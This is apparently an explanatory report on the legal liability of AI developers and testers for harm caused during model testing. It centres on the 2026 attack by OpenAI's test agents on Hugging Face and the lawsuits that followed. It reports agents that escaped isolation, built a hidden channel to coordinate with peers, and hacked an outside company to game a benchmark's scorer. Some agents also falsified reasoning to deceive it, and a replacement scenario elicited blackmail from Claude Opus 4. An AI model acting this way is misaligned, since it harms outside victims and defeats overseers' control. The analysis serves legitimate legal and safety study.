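A developer could also try to sue. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil claims against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they were given, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. Longpre and colleagues treat both as real threats to red teamers, though they acknowledge that applying the first to attacks on AI models is legally complicated. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act narrowly. It held that a police officer who looked up a number plate for money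 had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. A researcher who types a forbidden prompt into an ordinary account seems to be in a similar position, so a claim for breach of contract is probably the more realistic danger.

The developer's permission to test the model does not cover other people's systems, so it does not protect a designer whose test reaches a stranger's computer. The American Act generally requires intentional access. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, the basic offence requires the offender to know that the access is unauthorised, while a more serious one can also cover recklessness about damaging a computer's operation. A designer who did not know the connection was open would have a strong defence to both British offences. A designer who deliberately put a hacking model online, foreseeing that it might damage somebody's system,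 would be at greater legal risk. A prosecutor would still have to show that the model's act counts as the designer's, and the law on that point is unsettled.

Criminal law can therefore treat a designer who never thought about the risk more leniently than one who considered it and took some precautions. Negligence law reduces this advantage because it covers risks the designer should have known about. No court has yet publicly applied either to the Irregular incidents. The Record reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer when it asked whether any victim was considering legal action or whether law enforcement had contacted them.

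Testers may also have to hand over their records. CMS's *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence* warns that people harmed by a model may demand the developer's test records in court, and may pursue outside testers as well as the developer. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document their adversarial testing, so they cannot lawfully avoid this risk by keeping no records. Records can also help a careful tester, since a log of the checks before each run may be the best evidence that the tester was not negligent.

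### Material that testers may not create

Some material is illegal to create for any purpose. The main example is sexual imagery of children, which British law prohibits even if it is computer-generated. A tester who deliberately prompted a model for such an image and got one could commit an offence. The developer's consent would make no difference, because a company can waive its own claims but cannot authorise a crime.

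This makes it hard to find out whether a safeguard works. In November 2025 the UK government announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let it authorise selected AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models for this ability. Testers cannot rely on the announcement alone, because the protection depends on legislation and on their own authorisation. A university researcher without authorisation would still have to use indirect evidence, for example by checking whether a model's training data contained such images.

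### A safe harbour for testers

A safe harbour protects people from legal action as long as they meet certain conditions. Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to offer two kinds. Under the legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows its rules for reporting flaws. Under the technical safe harbour, it promises to make reasonable efforts not to suspend these testers' accounts, and to reinstate any it suspends by mistake.

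In return, researchers would agree to test only the systems in scope, avoid harming users or destroying data, and report flaws promptly. They would usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period, typically 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would stop testing, report it immediately and delete their copies.

The most important condition is who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic already protected some security research in 2024, but each kept the final decision for itself. A developer embarrassed by a finding could decide that the researcher had acted in bad faith. Longpre and colleagues wanted independent review instead. Universities or non-profit organisations could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of the researchers' accounts, or developers could let outsiders review suspensions afterwards.

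Adoption has been partial. After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety, though the scope remained somewhat unclear. Researchers had also petitioned for an exemption from the US copyright rule on technical locks, but the Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, partly because it attributed many of the obstacles to the companies' own terms rather than to the statute. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its signatories promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, but Meta declined to sign.

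Feffer and colleagues, who measured the effect of red-teaming instructions, asked developers for permission to test and received no reply. A general safe harbour is meant to solve this problem. Without permission, a researcher can give up, go ahead and risk a suspended account, or use open models, which anyone can download and run. Feffer and colleagues relied mainly on open models, and the one proprietary model they added behaved very differently. Researchers who test only open models may therefore learn little about the products most people use.

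A safe harbour could shelter careless testing, since a researcher who expects no lawsuit has less reason to check the network. An attacker might also claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on what the person did, judged afterwards, and not on who the person is. Somebody who strayed outside the agreed scope or damaged a system would lose it, and malicious use would remain illegal.

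Judging a researcher's good faith after the fact works well for lawsuits but less well for suspended accounts. A later finding of bad faith can't prevent damage that a suspension could have stopped. Vetting researchers in advance would help, but it would also favour people at well-connected institutions, which is one of the problems the proposal was meant to solve.

The objection has less force for harm to outsiders, because the promise binds only the developer that makes it. Suppose an independent researcher repeats the invoice test on a released model and leaves the mail system connected to the internet. The developer has promised not to sue her for breaking its terms, but she may lose that protection because she harmed somebody outside the scope. The bookkeeper's company made no such promise and can still claim its money back.

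## When a developer is liable for what its model does in a test

Under American law, a company that loses money because of an AI developer's safety test has four main grounds for suing the developer. It can argue that the developer is responsible for its model as an employer is for an employee, that the developer broke an anti-hacking law, that the developer was careless, or that the developer is liable however careful it was. No court appears to have decided such a case, but the State of California and a non-profit organisation are both suing OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models.

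### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, a model has to break into a practice program through a specified flaw and retrieve a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that use software tools without a person directing each step. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and others on a more capable internal model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its released models from carrying out cyberattacks. It intended to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet.

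Both barriers failed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal server. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve because of an oversight. They looked for a way to fool the program that scored the test, and hoped to find clues in Hugging Face's systems about how it worked. They expected the program to read their records and disqualify any agent that had cheated, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed with answers they had already worked out.

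According to California, the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the intruders reached five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. They also obtained internal data and passwords, which left the company with a potentially costly clean-up.

The investigators, who worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, found that the agents had recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside the scope of their task. The agents joined in because they thought it would help the shared effort to cheat, and because they tended to help their "peers". Of 533 agents that had been using the message channel for some hours before the attack, more than 90% soon took part. A court that relied on the transcripts would have to allow for the fact that about 7% of those METR evaluated also contained small falsified passages,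 apparently to test a way of deceiving the scoring program.

A person who had written such reasoning would have little defence, but under most of the legal routes the case against OpenAI depends on what its employees knew and did.

### Treating the model as an employee

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have to pay for the damage even if it had trained and supervised him well. This rule, called vicarious liability, doesn't extend to a model, as the law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*. An AI system is not a legal person and has no duties under tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongs, so it cannot commit a wrong for which an employer would be liable. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American law that judges often consult, similarly treats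 a computer program as an instrument of the person using it.

Weil also considers what would follow if AI systems did have such duties. An employer is liable for an employee's wrongs only if they are connected with the job. A nightclub is liable if its bouncer breaks a customer's arm by being too rough at the door, but not if he leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. Weil thinks OpenAI would probably be liable under this rule, because the models were pursuing the goal OpenAI had set, which was a high score.

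METR's report, published about a month later, makes the comparison less clear. Some agents sacrificed their own chance of passing to run experiments for hundreds of others, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. A court could still connect this with the job, since the agents were trying to score well on OpenAI's test, but their behavior is not much like that of a bouncer who is too rough at the door.

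### Hacking laws and intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows some victims to sue if they have lost at least $5,000. Hugging Face's clean-up may well have cost that much. But the access must be intentional, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, says in the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* that an agent's intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, thinks the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. One part of the Act covers reckless damage, but only if the access was intentional. The Act also rules out civil claims over the negligent design of software.

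Federal charges against OpenAI seem unlikely for now. FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes, and nobody has accused the company of that.

Intent is easier to prove when the developer wants its agent to enter the system. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Perplexity argued in *Amazon v. Perplexity* that the customer had given permission. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, finding that Amazon would probably win because the customer's permission was not the same as Amazon's. Perplexity appealed. It could hardly claim that the access was accidental, because it had built Comet to enter such accounts and knew that Amazon objected, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off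 the internet.

California's own hacking law covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes somebody else to. The non-profit suing OpenAI alleges that the company's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). If the court followed the *Global-Tech* definition of wilful blindness, it would need proof that somebody at OpenAI thought an intrusion highly probable and deliberately avoided finding out. Carelessness, such as overlooking a warning, would not be enough.

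### Negligence and foreseeable harm

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed it reasonable care, failed to take that care and so caused the loss. The defendant need only have foreseen harm of the same general kind, not the exact course of events. A hacking model with access to the internet is an obvious danger, and the isolation was there to prevent it. OpenAI has called its models' behaviour "unexpected" and "unprecedented", but harm of this kind can be foreseeable even if few people would have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves as these did.

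In July, Weil thought negligence would be hard to prove. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI was unreasonable to weaken the safeguards, but testing a less restricted model had benefits. OpenAI had also trained its models not to hack outsiders and had isolated the test.

Later allegations make the case look stronger. The non-profit's complaint draws largely on OpenAI's own technical report and on METR's. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gives the complaint's sequence of events:

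| Date | Alleged event |
|---|---|
| By 26 May | Agents find a way onto the internet through the internal server |
| 26 June | Agents take administrator control of the server |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the compromised server offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests, and agents soon build a new message channel |
| 10–11 July | Agents begin their attack on Hugging Face |

If this is right, the decision to resume on 7 July matters more than the decision to remove the filters. Anyone who took the server offline because agents had seized it already knew that the isolation had failed. If OpenAI removed the server for another reason and learned of the takeover later, the fault would lie more in its monitoring. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs, which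 leaves both possibilities open. The complaint also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

California also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The incidents don't show that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable unless they happened before it and OpenAI knew, or should have known, about them.

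OpenAI replied that the state "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. This may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it would be a weak defence to negligence. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none either, but the court still found a lack of care because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, can therefore affect what courts consider reasonable. The testing practices that Anthropic published in August could be used in the same way against a developer that ignores them in future.

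Even a careless developer might not have to pay for purely financial losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that local businesses could not recover income they lost because of a gas leak that had not damaged their property. Hugging Face would have a stronger claim because the agents entered and altered its systems, but OpenAI could argue that staff time spent on a clean-up is also a purely financial loss.

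### What a precaution is worth

Anthropic found harm to outsiders in six of 141,006 test runs, which gives a rough probability for the Hand formula's comparison of a precaution's cost with the expected loss. If each harmful run had cost its victim $500,000, an invented figure, the expected loss would have been

(6 / 141,006) × $500,000 ≈ $21 per run,

or $3 million in all. As with Irregular's scenario, a network check that protects many runs would easily have been worth its cost, but paying somebody to watch every run for several hours would have cost far more than $21 a run.

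But the average conceals large differences, because a run can reach a stranger only if its environment has an outside connection. If 1,000 of the runs had one, the expected loss on each was $3,000, enough to pay a person to watch it. A tester who doesn't know which environments are connected can't use this figure directly, but it shows how much finding out would be worth.

The record of past harm also leaves out disasters that have not happened yet. If every run carried a one-in-ten-million chance of a $1 billion loss, that would add $100 to the expected loss per run, nearly five times the figure from the actual incidents. Nobody could confirm or rule out such a small probability from 141,006 runs. The plaintiff and the developer could therefore agree about the past incidents and still disagree about which precautions were worth their cost.

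The calculation is harder to apply to the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the 700 agents joined because others already had, so their actions were not separate accidents. The risk came from running so many agents where they could communicate, and a court would have to compare the cost of separating them properly with the danger from the whole group.

### Weil's argument for strict liability

Weil would make developers liable without any inquiry into care. His argument has five steps:

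1. The law already imposes strict liability for activities that remain dangerous even when people do them carefully, such as blasting, crop dusting and keeping wild animals.
2. Developing frontier AI is such an activity. OpenAI had rules against conduct like this, trained its models to follow them and isolated the test, yet the attack still happened.
3. Negligence law is a poor substitute. The victim would have to establish what reasonable care is in a field where developers themselves cannot verify that a model is aligned, and the developer holds the evidence.
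4. A developer that must pay for all the harm it causes has an incentive to find the cheapest way of reducing it.
5. Developers should therefore be liable for such harm however careful they were.

The second step is the most doubtful. If OpenAI resumed its tests two days after removing a server that its agents had taken over, the attack is a poor example of danger that remains after reasonable care. Anthropic thinks its own incidents would not have happened in a properly isolated environment. If good isolation is enough, a careful developer can avoid the harm, and negligence law gives it a reason to do so. Weil could answer that OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown flaw, and that more capable models will find more of them. Both points can be true, in which case the need for strict liability will grow as models improve.

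The fourth step is stronger because it covers how much a developer tests as well as how carefully. Under negligence law, a developer that takes every reasonable precaution doesn't pay for harm that still occurs, whether it launches a hundred agents or ten thousand. Under strict liability it pays for that harm too, which gives it a reason to run fewer agents at once.

Critics can object that the same incentive might discourage useful testing, because it makes the tests that find dangerous behaviour before release more expensive. The effect depends on whether strict liability also covers harm after release. Suppose a set of tests carries $3 million in expected claims and would prevent $10 million in harm to the public. A developer that had to pay only for accidents during testing would save money by skipping the tests. If it also had to pay for the harm to the public, skipping them would cost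 it $7 million more than running them, excluding the price of the tests themselves. Weil's proposal largely avoids this problem because it covers frontier development as a whole, not only accidents in testing.

The objection that strict liability could discourage disclosure is harder to answer. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events without identifying the model behind them, and the public learned whose model it was when OpenAI came forward. A developer that expected to pay automatically might have stayed silent. But negligence law also discourages openness, because a detailed report can give a plaintiff the proof of fault they need. Under strict liability, a developer would have more reason to hide that its model did the damage but less reason to hide how it happened. A legal duty to report incidents, with penalties for concealment, would address concealment of a model's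 involvement better than a weaker liability rule would.

### Losses too large to pay

Liability stops deterring developers when the damage exceeds what they could pay. Weil therefore wants frontier developers to carry insurance by the time they first use a model internally. For risks too large to insure, he proposes punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, based on how much of that risk the developer took.

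Suppose a developer runs 100 tests, each with a one in a million chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $100,000 per test, or $10 million in total. If one test causes $500,000 of ordinary damage and the victim sues, the court could add $10 million in punitive damages to make the developer pay for the risk of all 100 tests. Existing law makes this difficult. California generally allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, and the US Supreme Court has said they should rarely reach ten times the victim's compensation. In this example, they would be twenty times the compensation.

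The nuclear industry has a different arrangement, which Kierans and colleagues describe. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the industry must pay for an accident at the insurance available to it. Victims get paid quickly up to that amount, but the cap doesn't limit the damage.

### The Rhode Island and New York bills

Legislators in Rhode Island and New York have introduced bills that would make somebody liable whenever an AI system does something that would be a tort if a human did it. Weil writes that the developer would be liable, however careful it had been, if neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended the conduct or was negligent about it.

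The liability in these bills is narrower than strict liability for a dangerous activity. A victim would not have to prove that the developer was careless, but would have to show that the model did something that would be wrongful if a person did it. The attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly count. If a model damaged a stranger's computer through a fault that no careful person could have avoided, the bills might not help the stranger.

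The bills could also have the surprising effect of sparing developers automatic liability when a contractor runs the test. Irregular accepts that it left its test network open. If a court treated Irregular as the user and found it negligent, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI would not be automatically liable under the bills, although a victim could still try to prove that these companies were careless themselves. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was both developer and user, so it could not have passed the liability to a customer.

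### California's ban on blaming the machine

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" at issue in the case. The section doesn't require that the system has been released, so it covers tests.

The rules on causation help explain the ban. If a shopkeeper carelessly leaves his door unlocked and a thief takes a customer's coat, the shopkeeper may argue that the thief's free choice, not the unlocked door, was the legal cause of the loss. Without the new section, a developer might have tried to argue that its model, not the developer's own conduct, was the legal cause of the harm.

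The section removes this one argument and leaves the others.

| OpenAI's possible argument | Effect of section 1714.46 |
|---|---|
| The agents did it on their own | Barred |
| Nothing that OpenAI did caused the loss | Allowed |
| Nobody could have foreseen harm of this kind | Allowed |
| OpenAI took reasonable care | Allowed |
| Another person or organisation was partly at fault | Allowed, as evidence of comparative fault |

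Comparative fault divides responsibility for a loss among those who contributed to it. OpenAI could argue that whoever left working Hugging Face credentials on the internet, where one of the agents found them, shares the fault. If Hugging Face had left them there and a jury assigned it 10% of the fault, the company would recover $450,000 of a $500,000 loss in a negligence case. OpenAI could not assign a share to the agents, because that would amount to the barred defence.

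OpenAI can argue that no reasonable developer would have expected its agents to cooperate, but it is barred from arguing that it is innocent because they chose to. These arguments may be hard to separate because the same evidence could support both, so judges will have to decide which argument the evidence is for.

The section also creates no new claim. A plaintiff suing for negligence must still prove carelessness, and one suing under the hacking law must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Arguing that OpenAI lacked knowledge is different from arguing that the agents acted autonomously, even though their autonomy helps explain the lack of knowledge.

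### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026 under California's Unfair Competition Law. That law prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices, and a private plaintiff can use it to enforce other laws. LASST's claim relies on section 1714.46 and the state's hacking law. LASST cannot sue directly under the hacking law because it does not own or lease the affected computers or data.

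Hugging Face is not taking part in the case. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told *WIRED* that his organisation went ahead because "the obvious potential plaintiff" was not acting. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

OpenAI is likely to challenge LASST's standing, meaning its right to bring the case. The Unfair Competition Law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. LASST says its employees diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the attack. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association whose staff had spent more than 200 hours responding to an insurer's policy. The court required that the work serve the association's existing mission and not be preparation for the lawsuit. LASST has a reasonable case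 on the first condition. The second may be harder for an organisation of lawyers to meet, since briefing regulators on the legal issues in an attack resembles preparing to sue over it.

Standing also affects how much section 1714.46 can help LASST. The section applies when AI has allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and OpenAI could argue that the agents harmed Hugging Face, not LASST, which chose to spend time on the incident.

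LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without permission, including through its agents. It isn't asking for damages, which the Unfair Competition Law doesn't provide. The order might not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI says it learned what was happening only afterwards. LASST also seeks a broader order against unfair practices that threaten serious harm. That order could cover how OpenAI tests its models, but a judge would have to decide which precautions it required.

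California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. He also uses the Unfair Competition Law, under which the state does not have to show a loss of its own. Part of his case is that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, which he could prove even if no hacking law applied. The state wants OpenAI to change its practices, return improperly obtained money, give up any profits from the alleged violations and pay a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the penalties would come to

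80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

That is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. The court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled, but the orders and the surrender of profits probably matter more.

The state also calls OpenAI's testing a public nuisance, a wrong that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Because a break-in at one company does not obviously fit that definition, Bonta relies on the danger to other businesses, public institutions and internet users, and argues that this danger outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. The argument is close to a Hand calculation for the whole public, and the other incidents matter more here than in a claim by a single victim.

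No court appears to have ruled on the merits of either case by mid-November 2026. Florida sued OpenAI in June and in September asked a judge to stop the company from developing models without independent oversight.

### Claims between developers and contractors

When several parties contribute to a loss, the victim and the defendants have separate questions to settle. Suppose the bookkeeper's company in the invoice case loses $100,000 because the contractor left the mail system connected. The developer knew that this version of the model tended to forge invoices but supplied it without warning the contractor. A California jury assigns 70% of the fault to the contractor and 30% to the developer.

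The company can generally collect its whole financial loss from either the developer or the contractor. If the company collects $100,000 from the developer, which probably has more money, the developer can claim $70,000 from the contractor. If the contractor is bankrupt, the developer bears the full loss.

Contracts can change how the defendants split liability. If the testing agreement limits the contractor's liability to its $20,000 fee, the developer may recover only that much from the contractor and have to absorb the other $80,000. The company never signed the agreement, so the limit does not reduce what it can collect.

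A developer that was not at fault has a better defence, because those who hire an independent contractor are not normally liable for the contractor's negligence. Courts make exceptions for work that is dangerous without special precautions. A plaintiff could argue that testing a hacking model without its usual filters falls under this exception, which would make Anthropic or Meta liable for Irregular's mistake without proof that either developer was at fault. The agreements between Irregular and its customers are not public, so outsiders cannot tell which company would ultimately pay.

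OpenAI has fewer parties with whom to share liability for the Hugging Face incident because it ran the test itself. The researchers who made ExploitGym included impossible tasks by mistake, but they would have a good argument that this did not require anyone to connect a hacking model to outside networks.

### Testing before release in the European Union

The EU's two main laws mostly start to apply when a developer releases its model. The revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. But a manufacturer is not liable if it shows that it had not placed the product on the market or put it into service, which will usually be true of a model still in testing. Only individuals can claim, and not for property they use only for work, so Hugging Face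 could not have claimed under the directive even if a released product had attacked it.

The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real-world conditions", which means trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. If a European institute deliberately gave a model access to the open internet, as the UK's AISI did, that might count as real-world testing. An accidental escape probably wouldn't, because the developer meant to run a simulation.

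Once developers release the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU, they must assess and reduce serious risks, test the models adversarially and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July attack, was already available to the public, so these duties may have applied to it if OpenAI offered it in the EU. It is less clear whether they extend to an internal test of the same model with its filters off. A breach can lead to a fine, but the Act does not give victims a right to compensation.

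Kierans and colleagues argue that dangers from frontier models can appear during training, before anyone deploys them, when EU law gives outsiders the least protection. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove causation, but the European Commission abandoned it in 2025. Victims therefore rely mainly on national law, which can be more generous. French law, for example, makes the keeper of a thing liable for the damage it does, without proof of carelessness. Lawyers dispute whether a running model is a thing in its developer's keeping, but if French courts accepted that it is, a bookkeeper's company in Lyon could have a stronger claim than one in San Francisco.

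## How public reports assign blame

Courts may take years to decide who must pay for the attack on Hugging Face. Meanwhile, most people learn who was to blame from company statements and news stories. Two accurate accounts of the same event can leave very different impressions, so it helps to check the subject of the main sentence, which instructions the account includes, whether it mentions that testers had removed safeguards, and how often the behaviour occurred.

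### The blackmail headlines

Anthropic first described its blackmail scenario in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the technical report published with that model in May 2025. In this version, the model's target was an engineer instead of an executive, and the system prompt told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails said its replacement shared its values. Anthropic added that the model strongly preferred ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, and that the scenario's only options were blackmail or accepting replacement.

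TechCrunch's headline was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". The BBC's was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". In both, the model is the subject and the present tense suggests a habit. Someone who read only TechCrunch's headline could reasonably think that real engineers had tried to switch Claude off and that it had threatened them. Both articles later explained that the scenario offered no better option, but many people read only the headline.

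The headlines did not exaggerate the frequency, since 84% is most of the time. They left out the conditions under which it was measured. If one office task in a million put the model in such a position, and it never blackmailed anyone otherwise, its overall rate would be

0.84 × 1/1,000,000,

or less than one case in a million tasks. Nobody knows the true figure for such situations, so the 84% cannot tell an employer how likely its own assistant is to blackmail anyone.

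### What the grammar changes

Wording can affect blame even when the facts stay the same. In *Subtle Linguistic Cues Influence Perceived Blame and Financial Liability* (2010), the psychologists Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky gave people accounts of accidents that differed only in the form of the verb. One account might say that a woman had ignited a napkin, and the other that the napkin had ignited. People who read the first kind of account blamed the person involved more and wanted them to pay more. The effect held even for a famous accident that participants watched on video.

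*AnthroScore* (2024), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, is a systematic study of how human technology sounds in research papers and the news. The researchers hid the name of the technology in each sentence and used a language model to estimate which pronoun would fill the gap. The score is

log(P(human pronoun) / P(non-human pronoun)),

so a sentence in which "she" is three times as likely as "it" scores about 1.1, and one in which they are equally likely scores 0. Scores in computer science papers rose steadily over 15 years, and news headlines scored higher than the papers they cited.

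The study predates the 2026 incidents and measures how human a technology sounds, not how much blame readers give it. It also does not show that writers should avoid active verbs. "Claude deleted a user's account" is accurate, while "an account was deleted" omits the model as well as the people involved. It is better to keep the active verb and add those people.

### "Rogue", "escaped", "hacked" and "misconfiguration"

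Each of the words that dominated coverage in 2026 draws attention to one party and away from another.

| Word | What it suggests | Whom it tends to excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue | The model abandoned its orders | Whoever gave the orders |
| Escaped | The model got through a barrier | The test designer, who seems to have built one |
| Hacked | The model attacked a system | Whoever told it to attack something |
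| Misconfiguration | A setting was wrong | The model, and whoever chose or failed to check the setting |

Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* discusses the attack on Hugging Face. The word "rogue" fits in that OpenAI's agents ignored the limits of their task. But they did so to get a high score on OpenAI's own test, and the word may lead readers to think the agents had stopped working for OpenAI altogether.

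Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* describes the same agents as having "escaped their isolated environment". This is fair, because they used a previously unknown flaw to get out. The phrase would be wrong for the Claude incidents, where the connection was already open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point. Engadget's headline that Gemini had "escaped its testing environment" has the same problem, since Irregular had left that network open too.

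The word "hacked" is usually accurate, but it leaves out that the models were taking hacking tests. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) makes a related mistake when it describes models that receive "innocuous instructions" and respond with actions nobody intended. OpenAI had told its agents to break into practice programs, which is hardly an innocuous instruction, even though the target they hit was unintended.

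"Misconfiguration" can be just as misleading. In July Anthropic wrote that "a misconfiguration left the machines" with internet access, without identifying who had configured them. Meta wrote "a misconfiguration by Irregular", which names who made the error but leaves out Meta's own duty to check.

Even careful accounts differ in what they disclose. The table compares two accounts of the Claude incidents with two accounts of the attack on Hugging Face. The Hugging Face accounts are The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* and METR and Redwood Research's published summary of their investigation.

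| Account | Who acts | Instructions | Safeguards | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | Claude; "a misconfiguration" | Find the flag; no internet access; no limits on where to look | Filters off, safety training on | Six of 141,006 runs |
| Axios | Anthropic's models; "a misunderstanding" | The same, without the missing limits | Additional safeguards off | Three incidents in more than 141,000 runs |
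| The Decoder | OpenAI's models | A cybersecurity benchmark | Removal not mentioned | About 17,600 actions |
| METR and Redwood | Agents | Capture flags, some of them impossible to get legitimately | Effectiveness outside the agreed scope | About 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 in the attack |

According to the software company ElcomSoft, Hugging Face published its first account of the attack on 16 July and OpenAI came forward five days later, so that first account could not have named OpenAI.

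Early accounts can also get an attack's purpose wrong. The Decoder reported that the models were trying to steal test solutions, which was the common understanding until METR found that the main purpose was to trick the scoring program. METR also estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The rest came mainly from an unreleased model, so a headline naming only Sol would have attributed most of the attack to the wrong model.

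The share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents are counted. About 58% of those on the message board joined (700 of 1,200). If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents in total, which would be consistent with its "tens of thousands", the share was 3.5%. The first figure is more useful to someone worried about agents that can communicate, and the second to someone estimating how often a test like this produces an attacker.

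### Blameless postmortems

In its July account, Anthropic wrote that many factors had contributed to the incidents. It said that, "consistent with a blameless postmortem culture", it was "approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were ours alone".

A postmortem is a review held after something goes wrong. Software companies took the blameless kind largely from aviation and medicine. Suppose an engineer deletes a customer database by typing a command into the wrong window. If she expects to be punished, she may hide what she did. In a blameless review, the reviewers assume she meant well and ask why one command could delete the whole database. This makes it safer for her to be honest, and the company is more likely to fix the tool.

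The practice protects employees from their employer but does not settle what the company owes to outsiders, and Anthropic's wording does not settle it either. By writing "as if," Anthropic takes on the work of fixing the problem without saying that it is responsible or admitting fault for the harm. Fixing the problem adds little legal risk, because American judges generally do not let plaintiffs use later repairs to prove negligence. The factual admissions in the same account are more useful to a plaintiff. Anthropic conceded that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped.

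The passage is also generous to Irregular, which Anthropic could have blamed as Meta did. If a company publicly blames its contractor, the contractor's staff may become less willing to report mistakes.

More seriously, Anthropic gave the model the benefit of the doubt as well. In a blameless review, reviewers can assume an engineer acted in good faith because they are not investigating her character, but a model's tendencies are among the main things safety investigators have to discover. In July Anthropic wrote that Claude "did what capture-the-flag exercises train cyber experts to do", but in September it concluded that Claude had been reckless.

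### Who gets to investigate

The developer usually investigates first, because it has the transcripts, the model and the training data. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) was disappointed by the lack of self-reflection in OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack, especially about decision-making and safety culture. He found METR's report much more revealing.

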